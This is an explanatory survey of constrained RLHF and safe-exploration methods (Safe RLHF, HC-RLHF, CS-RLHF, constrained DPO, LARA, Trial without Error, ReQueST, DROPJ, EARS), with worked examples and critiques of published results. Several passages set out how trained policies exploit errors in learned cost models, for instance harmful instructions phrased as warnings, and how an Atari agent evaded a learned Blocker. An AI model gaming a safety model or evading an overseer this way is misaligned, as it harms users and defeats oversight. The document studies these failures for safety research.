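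The labels set the cost's zero point, which comparisons alone don't determine. For each pair of responses, the cost model's loss has one term for the comparison and one for each response's label. The label terms push the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it.

Dai and colleagues would have liked to require ĉ(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average to at most d. They set d to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Training then alternates between the language model and the Lagrange multiplier, with the update

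λ_{k+1} = λ_k × exp(α λ_k (average learned cost − d))

With λ at 1, α at 0.04 and a cost limit of −3, an average learned cost of −1 exceeds the limit by 2 and raises λ by about 8%. The language model's objective is (r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ), so the weights on reward and cost always add to 1. At λ = 3, helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight. A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its version at the start of the round.

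### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave both harmful and harmless answers. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and expanded the training set with the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The next table gives the learned models' accuracy on held-out judgements.

| Round | Reward model: pairs ranked correctly | Cost model: pairs ranked correctly | Cost model: responses classified correctly as safe or unsafe |
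|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 74% | 96% |
| 2 | 76% | 76% | 85% |
| 3 | 77% | 74% | 86% |

On the evaluation prompts, people labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human raters also compared the models' answers directly. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gaps imply that people would find Beaver-v3's answer more helpful about 89% of the time and more harmless about 80%.

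A fixed penalty did worse than Safe RLHF when Dai and colleagues trained models on r̂ − νĉ with seven weights ν from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged this comparison, still rated those models below Safe RLHF. Using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did, which suggests that the rankings give the policy information that yes-or-no labels do not.

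The fall in harmful responses is strong evidence because it is based on people's labels rather than the cost model's own scores. But the evidence covers only one small model, single-turn conversations, and prompts the project assembled itself, including a tenth of each batch of attack prompts.

### Can people judge help and harm separately?

Safe RLHF needs people who can rank a dangerous answer as the more helpful one without letting their disapproval affect the ranking. If they can't, the reward model partly measures safety, the cost model partly measures helpfulness, and the multiplier no longer controls the trade-off between them.

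Dai and colleagues tested this by asking for a single overall preference about the first round's responses. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In quality checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

Agreement rises modestly, from 61.65% to 66.53%. If each comparison has a right answer that every rater finds independently with the same probability, raters are right 74% of the time at the lower figure and 79% at the higher.

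The same project also provides evidence that the two judgments are hard to separate. In early consultations with the annotation firm, the researchers learned that workers might struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote two guides with examples. They also kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time. Selected and trained raters can therefore give separate answers fairly consistently. But agreement doesn't show that the two answers are independent, and ordinary users who click on the better of two replies have had no such training.

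Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extend the method to models that answer questions about images, where safety is harder to judge. They found plain safe-or-unsafe labels unworkable because annotators looked at different parts of an image and interpreted it differently. They added three grades of harm (minor, moderate and severe) and a seven-point safety scale from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0 or 1, and a refusal with warnings and guidance scores 2 or 3. Useful advice thus raises the safety score, so helpfulness and safety overlap by design.

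### What is left of the constrained problem

Safe RLHF keeps the objective, limit and multiplier of a constrained Markov decision process. The transitions hardly matter, because each response is a complete episode and its reward and cost come only at the last word.

The limit on average cost permits more here than it did for the courier robot, because a learned cost can be far below zero and offset the cost of harmful answers. With a limit of −3, a model may give nine answers with a cost of −4 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 6. If its harmless answers had a cost of −13 each, half of its answers could be harmful with a cost of 7 each, and the average would still be −3. The average also covers all prompts, so a model could give a harmful answer to every request about one rare topic and stay within the limit.

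Any guarantee also applies to the learned cost. The true average cost of the trained policy is

average learned cost + average of (true cost − learned cost)

where both averages run over the responses that the trained policy writes. Training can hold the first term below d. The accuracy figures for Safe RLHF's cost model concern the second term, but only for responses that earlier policies wrote.

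### How training finds the models' errors

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request in three ways, and the learned models score them as follows.

| Answer | Truly harmful? | Learned reward | Learned cost | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | 1 | −5 | 50% |
| Plain instructions | Yes | 4 | 5 | 49% |
| Instructions phrased as a warning | Yes | 4 | −3 | 1% |

The cost model classifies 99% of the original responses correctly. But with a limit of −3, the best policy according to the learned models is to give the third answer every time. This policy earns the highest reward and meets the limit exactly, but every answer it gives is harmful. The constraint makes matters worse in this example, because it rules out the harmful answers that the cost model classifies correctly and leaves the ones it misclassifies.

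In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and trained policies on smaller reward models that had learned from it. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its score from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The KL penalty in RLHF slows it by keeping the policy near responses that people have judged.

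In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) studied objectives that combine several reward models. They found that the point where increasing the reward starts to lower quality depends on how the models correlate. To avoid passing that point, they constrain the reward itself. They set a threshold for each model where it stops being a useful guide, and use Lagrange multipliers to adjust the models' weights so that the policy stays within the thresholds. But developers need an independent measure of quality to find those thresholds, and people train reward models because they lack one.

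A learned cost can also mislead training, as it did in Li and colleagues' robot experiments. Safe RLHF partly defends against this by training in rounds, with people labelling new responses from the latest policy before the next round begins. In the example above, they would see the disguised instructions in the second round and label them unsafe. People can correct only the errors that they recognise and that appear in responses to the sampled prompts.

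### Testing the limit before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different gap. Even if the cost model were perfect, Safe RLHF would estimate its average from a sample and could end training above the limit by chance. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and uses them for a final test. A trained model passes if

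average learned cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ d

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t distribution. For 90% confidence t is about 1.28. If the costs have a standard deviation of 8, the average has to be 0.16 below the limit with 4,000 responses and 1.03 below it with 100. A model that fails the test stays unreleased, and the algorithm reports that it found no solution. To make failure less likely, training itself adds a margin proportional to the standard deviation to the average cost.

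The theorem guarantees that the algorithm returns a model over the limit with probability at most δ, which is chosen by whoever runs the algorithm. It assumes that the test responses are independent, their average is normally distributed, and users will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. The normal approximation is reasonable for thousands of responses, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about prompts fails once attackers look for new phrasings.

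The theorem isn't about true harm, so it doesn't assume that the human data are accurate. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, without safety labels. These comparisons don't determine the zero point of the cost, which could differ from prompt to prompt. HC-RLHF can therefore certify with high confidence that a number is below zero even though no human judgement has established what zero means. Safety labels would establish this, and the test allows their use.

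In 30 trials with a small model and δ at 10%, none of the returned models exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only 4% of the time. Another experiment tested five limits from 0 to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

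A test of the average cost still allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. RAD, another method with Chittepu as first author, limits the whole cost distribution instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAD imposes a dominance constraint and uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another, to solve the constrained problem. In its simplest form, dominance means that the new policy exceeds any given cost level no more often than a reference policy does. If 5% of the reference policy's answers have a cost above 0 and 1% have a cost above 5, then at most 5% of the new policy's answers can have a cost above 0 and at most 1% can have a cost above 5. Making refusals extra safe can't compensate for exceeding either limit.

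This form of dominance requires less from the human data than an average does. The responses must be in the right order, both within and across prompts, but stretching the cost scale or moving its zero point doesn't change the result. It still misses a harmful answer that the cost model ranks among the safe ones.

### A fixed penalty with a certificate

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight on the excess over the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

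J_r(π) − λ × max(0, J_c(π) − d)

C3PO uses the same kind of penalty for robots. The certificate holds because the best policy for this objective scores at least as high on it as the best feasible policy, which incurs no penalty. The first policy's excess over the limit is therefore at most the difference in the two policies' rewards divided by λ, and a large enough λ makes that as small as the designer likes.

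Pandit and colleagues state that λ ≥ R_max/ε keeps the excess within ε if no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value. This bound is enough when rewards are never negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, those of two policies can differ by 2R_max, and λ has to be twice as large. With R_max at 10 and an allowed excess of 0.01, λ would be 1,000 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. The certificate doesn't cover the models they trained, because they used "a fixed moderate λ" and no information about R_max, and because training a neural network doesn't reliably find the best policy. Like Safe RLHF, the certificate concerns the average learned cost.

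The theorem takes the cost model as given, so any link to real harm depends on the labels used to train that model. Instead of asking people to compare answers for harm, Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on 2,500 prompt–response pairs that people labelled safe or unsafe. An answer counts as unsafe if it could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent. People therefore don't have to rank two harmless answers by harmfulness, but an answer that could help a burglar is labelled unsafe even if a novelist asked for it.

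They argue that comparisons corrupt Safe RLHF's cost model. With k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the pressure to rank one safe response above another could push its score above zero. That count doesn't match Safe RLHF's published loss, which includes both responses' labels in every pair, so six responses give 15 comparison terms and 30 label terms. In a pair of safe responses, once the more harmful one's score reaches zero, its label pushes the score down with a force of at least 0.5. The comparison pushes the score up with a force of less than 0.5 as long as it is higher than the other response's score. If every response had its own adjustable score and the rankings agreed with the labels, no safe response could settle above zero. A neural network that shares its parameters across responses could still score some safe responses above zero.

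Their measurements raise more doubts about Safe RLHF. They generated 1,000 responses with a Safe RLHF model and had people check them. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94. The CS-RLHF classifier passed 786, and people confirmed 714 of those as safe, so the older cost model had rejected more than 600 safe responses. In one example it scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained the words "dangerous and unethical". These figures are hard to reconcile with the 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, though the prompts were different, which may explain part of the gap.

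People also compared CS-RLHF's answers to 1,172 prompts with answers from Safe RLHF, SACPO and P-SACPO. The last two methods train directly on comparisons. A tie counts as half a win in the percentages.

| Opponent | CS-RLHF more helpful | CS-RLHF more harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO | 57% | 51% |

The paper's abstract claims a preference of about 60% on both measures, but the table doesn't show that result against any single opponent. On 120 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe answers and CS-RLHF gave 14. But the cost model that labeled those answers was the one CS-RLHF had been trained to satisfy.

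### Training without separate reward and cost models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β reveals the reward it maximises:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π_ref is the starting model. The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can train the policy directly to predict people's comparisons.

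Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend this to a constraint. They first train one model by DPO on helpfulness comparisons. A second model should be the best policy for r − λc, so the two models together imply a cost:

difference in cost = (difference in the first model's implied score − difference in the second's)/λ

Suppose λ is 2, and response A's implied score is 3 higher than response B's under the first model but 1 lower under the second. A's implied cost is then 2 higher than B's, so people should call A more harmful 88% of the time. Training adjusts the second model until such predictions fit the harm comparisons.

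Updating the multiplier requires a cost scale with a fixed zero point, so several people judge whether each sampled response is safe. The algorithm converts the share who answer "unsafe" into a cost with the formula log(share/(1 − share)). If 27% say unsafe, the cost is about −1, and if 90% do, it is about 2.2. Unanimous answers give no finite cost, so the estimate needs many answers per response. The formula also treats the share who say "unsafe" as a measure of severity, so a minor insult that nearly everyone calls unsafe gets a higher cost than dangerous medical advice that only experts recognise.

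Du and colleagues prove that lost reward and excess cost both shrink towards zero with more training rounds, more comparisons and more labels. The proof assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that a strictly safe policy exists, and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. A variant of the algorithm doesn't need the last assumption because it collects new comparisons where coverage is poor. In both cases, the error bounds grow with the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, there are more than 10^45 responses of just ten fragments, so no real dataset approaches the limit in the theorem.

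The tested versions depart from the proof. Most fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These need two trained models instead of Safe RLHF's three and fit on one processor. The version that updates λ uses a cost model from the Safe RLHF project in place of the human labels, so it still needs a separate cost model. Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models scored the results. Beaver-v3 remained ahead on Safe RLHF's test prompts, while the new methods did best on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods.

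### Constraints on models that see images

Ji and colleagues cap the multiplier λ when training image-and-text models, because ordinary multiplier updates could make training collapse. The cap makes training steadier, but λ may stop rising before the policy meets its cost limit, and Ji and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. If λ were capped at 15, a courier robot that needs a λ of 20 to slow down would take the fast route forever, at four times its cost limit.

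The paper trains its reward and cost models on BeaverTails-V, a dataset with separate helpfulness and safety preferences for answers to 32,000 prompts. It cites evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, so at least some of the human feedback may come from a model. Harm was much harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%, hardly better than guessing. With 30,000, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

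They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge. For one of the three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the trained version's answers were judged safer than the original's in 58% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the test set. On the test set where that figure was 58%, training the same model for safety alone raised it to 96%, so the constrained version gave up a good deal of safety to be more helpful.

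### Enforcing the limit when the model answers

All these methods change the language model's parameters and must train it again for each new limit. LARA (Chittepu et al., 2026) leaves the model as it is and applies the constraint to its output. For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy under a KL penalty is the original model with each response's probability multiplied by exp((r̂ − λĉ)/β) and rescaled. The average cost of this policy never increases as λ increases, so a simple search can use a small set of calibration prompts to find the λ at which the cost meets the limit.

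The model can then generate N responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest r̂ − λĉ. Chittepu and colleagues report that this Best-of-N method performed best among those that leave the model unchanged, and came close to methods that retrain it. They also apply the score to one word fragment at a time, but regard that version as a heuristic.

A small calibration set provably gives a good estimate of λ if the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded and the calibration prompts resemble those in use. As with HC-RLHF, the proof does not cover the accuracy of the human data.

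The exact link between λ and the limit on expected cost holds for the reweighted policy, but they claim it for Best-of-N, which can behave differently. Suppose a model gives a full answer half the time, with reward 2 and cost 1, and a cautious answer otherwise, with reward 1 and cost −1. The limit is 0.5 and β is 1. With λ at 0, the reweighted policy gives the full answer 73% of the time at an average cost of 0.46, which is within the limit, so calibration leaves λ at 0. But the best of four responses is a full answer 94% of the time, and the average cost is 0.88, which exceeds the limit. To avoid this, the calibration would have to use the same N as the deployed system.

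Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses also exploits the cost model's errors, as training does. If 1% of a model's answers to a dangerous request are harmful but get the highest score, choosing the best of 100 samples instead of taking a single one raises the chance of returning a harmful answer from 1% to 63%.

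## How can people teach the limits before the agent has broken them?

Safe exploration needs a cost function from the agent's first step, but people usually teach one by judging what the agent has already done, including some behaviour that breaks the limit. A developer can have a chatbot write dangerous answers and ask people to label them before any user sees one, but by the time somebody labels a robot's collision as unsafe, the collision has happened.

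Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that an agent that learns its reward from people's preferences would still enter unsafe states if it trained in the real world.

To avoid harm from the start, an agent needs to know which outcomes are unacceptable and which actions lead to them. A human overseer supplies both by blocking dangerous actions as the agent attempts them. Alternatively, a learned model can predict where actions lead, and people can judge whether the predicted outcomes are acceptable.

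### Blocking actions by hand

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human overseer watch every step of an agent's early training, so nobody had to define a catastrophe in advance. The overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one before it reaches the environment, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.

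The overseer's decisions also train the Blocker, a neural network that learns to predict which actions the person would block. Once it performs well on decisions it hasn't seen, it permanently replaces the person. The Blocker does the job of a shield, but it is trained on examples rather than built from a written rule, so it comes with no proof of safety. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even though it would then block some harmless actions.

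The researchers tested this on three Atari video games and defined an outcome in each as catastrophic. A researcher oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
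| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

In Road Runner, the agent could gain points by dying at the right moment, because the game then repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more than on the harder second level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. This position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, which cut the average death rate to a twentieth.

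Training therefore exposed the Blocker's errors, as it exposes errors in a learned cost model. But in Pong, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, probably because a paddle's position is easy to recognise.

In a comparison, agents that had a human overseer at first and then received only a penalty for each catastrophe, without blocking, never stopped causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues attribute this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it continues to learn. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Attempts at catastrophic actions stopped completely only when the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its most probable action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place for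 as long as the agent is learning.

### How much watching this takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

total time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which works out to about 4.4 hours of oversight. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

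A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise. If the courier robot came close to a serious accident once in 500 fast deliveries, an overseer would have to watch about 60,000 of them to collect 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimate that an overseer would have to watch for at least a year. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments.

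The overseer also needs enough time to react. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. To save labour, they suggest calling the overseer only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. But the algorithm that triggers these calls must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

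*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that existing robot-learning systems generally rely on a person to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. One system it reviews, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from the intervention even if the person's correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene and to make the corrections. Because this agent learns at the same time as the robot, a person still has to catch the dangers it misses and take over.

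### Judging behaviour that has not happened

People can give feedback on simulated behaviour instead of real behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. It then uses this model to simulate behaviour, which a user labels step by step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent starts to act only when the user is satisfied with the reward model.

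The algorithm generates four kinds of simulated behaviour for the user to label:

- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal rewards that are mistakenly high;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in a corner far from the trap during training and in a corner close to it during testing. The reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned from feedback on real behaviour had rarely come near the trap in training, and they failed 75% of the time.

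This test left out the hardest part, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of the environment by hand. Each simulated behaviour was a single jump from the starting point to any place on the map, so the algorithm could put the agent inside the trap and ask for a label. A program with access to the true rewards gave the labels in place of a human user.

In a second test, a car-racing game, the algorithm did have to learn the model, and it did so from random driving, which could itself take the car off the road. Reddy and colleagues argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so the unsafe driving need not be repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random driving.

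*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tried this with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to avoid the edge, explored the arena for eight hours each, and these 160 hours of play were used to train the model. Contractors then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad every moment was.

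The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, even though the standard agent received the true reward. The remaining falls came mainly from the contractors' mistakes while exploring, which Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent.

They also repeated the process after deleting every recording that contained a fall, and the agent was about as safe as before. The model of the environment therefore did not need examples of falls. The contractors had drawn negative rewards whenever the agent was close to the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away from a danger that was visible in advance.

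However, people taught only part of the task. The curves rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers programmed a bonus of 100 for eating an apple.

### Giving reasons along with preferences

Generating informative clips can be slow. When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the car-racing game, each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute, and the user of the best version would have had to wait about four hours in total. In their own method, DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the learned model for five minutes, sometimes driving well and sometimes deliberately driving into danger. The algorithm then cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs.

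The user says whether each of two clips is safe and, if both are, which is better. These answers set a target for the preference that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the clips' learned rewards.

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | User prefers | Target chance of preferring the first | Reward difference that fits the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 | As large as possible |
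| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 | 0 |

A preference for faster driving thus trains the reward model towards a limited difference in reward, while a preference based on safety pushes the rewards as far apart as training allows. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the reason behind a preference its justification. They present a theorem that justifications make the learned reward prioritise safety, but the proof shows only that safety-based answers influence the reward model more strongly when its predictions are uncertain, not that the resulting policy is safe.

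The experimental evidence is better. After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without reasons. It also covered less of the track. A standard agent trained in the real game with the true reward drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps before it reached its best performance. DROPJ's agent took no unsafe steps in training because it never acted in the real game.

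That zero excludes the human driving used to train the model. The researchers played 600 episodes of the real game, sometimes leaving the road on purpose so the model would learn what happens there. If each episode took half a minute, as it did in the learned model, the driving took about five hours. A version of the game with potholes and other cars needed 800 episodes.

The method sometimes worked with less data. With only 25 episodes, the model could barely reproduce bends, but the car still drove fairly well and mostly stayed off the grass. With 10, planning no longer worked.

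DROPJ is also sensitive to mistakes about safety. The car stayed on the road even when the researchers reversed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but its performance collapsed when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. A second person who judged the same 600 pairs disagreed with the first on only 2% of the unsafe cases that both answered. However, both had skipped 172 pairs because the model's images were distorted or the right answer was debatable, so the 2% mostly reflects clear cases.

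Unlike a constrained MDP, DROPJ has no separate cost or limit. A designer who wants the car to spend at most 1% of its time on the grass has to adjust the targets in the table by trial and error, which can have surprising effects. When the researchers gave collisions with other cars a lower priority than potholes, the car hit more potholes too, because the collisions pushed it into them.

### Comparing outcomes without a model of the environment

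*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses neither recordings nor a learned model. Its method, EARS, begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. Together they choose a few measurable features and write a program to compute each one. For pandemic policy, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown.

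EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes by choosing a total for each feature at random from a plausible range. Someone might have to choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The algorithm learns a weight for each feature from these choices, and the weighted sum becomes the reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the learned rewards by using them to rank 500 real trajectories and comparing the results with the true reward's ranking. A score of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. In an insulin-dosing task where the true reward emphasised the patient's health, a reward learned from pairs that a language model had labelled using a realistic written description of the goal scored 0.85. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. But in a motorway task that balanced speed against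 safe distances, even a very detailed description gave scores of only 0.20 and 0.17.

No people took part in these experiments. In some of them, the labels came from the true reward, but it scored real steps rather than made-up totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute to the same 500 real trajectories they used for evaluation. This makes those results less independent than they look. The researchers also acknowledge that many of the made-up outcomes may be physically impossible, and that people may find these hard to judge. Because they trained no policies on the learned rewards, they didn't test whether an agent would exploit errors in them.

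EARS could help a designer state what counts as harm before an agent acts. For the courier robot, people could choose between 20 deliveries with two scrapes and 15 deliveries with none. But their answers would not show which route causes scrapes, so the robot would still need a safe way to find out. And if the language models leave out scrapes as a feature, people's comparisons cannot add it.

### Where these methods can work

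A person can judge a simulated danger only if the model can generate it. In the example of the lion on the bridge, a model trained on recordings without the lion would show an empty bridge, and people would approve of crossing it. The recordings must therefore contain the danger or at least its warning signs. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using records of past failures or staging mild ones, such as letting a vehicle stop gently against foam barriers or a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain.

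People must also recognise the danger when they see it. Judging clips gives them more time than live oversight does, since they can replay a clip, but the extra time doesn't help if the harm isn't visible.

A slow robot that moves among visible obstacles meets both conditions. People can steer it by remote control to collect recordings, gentle bumps do little damage, and anyone can see when it is about to hit a chair. The experiments with apples and racing cars resemble this case, but they were all simulated. Kazantzidis and colleagues name a laboratory robot as a next step.

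Some software tasks also suit live oversight, because the operator controls their speed. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system could hold back any action that might lead to a new state until a person has reviewed it. This works only if the reviewer can tell from the proposed action that it would cause harm, and if the delays don't slow learning too much. On a fast road, a person may have no time to block a mistake, but could still judge clips generated by a model trained on recordings of near misses.

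The methods are least suited to tasks where harm appears late. Reddy and colleagues doubt that users could judge an agent that manages a public transport system or chooses a series of drug treatments. A doctor who watched a simulated week of insulin doses might see nothing wrong with a schedule that damages the patient's kidneys over ten years.
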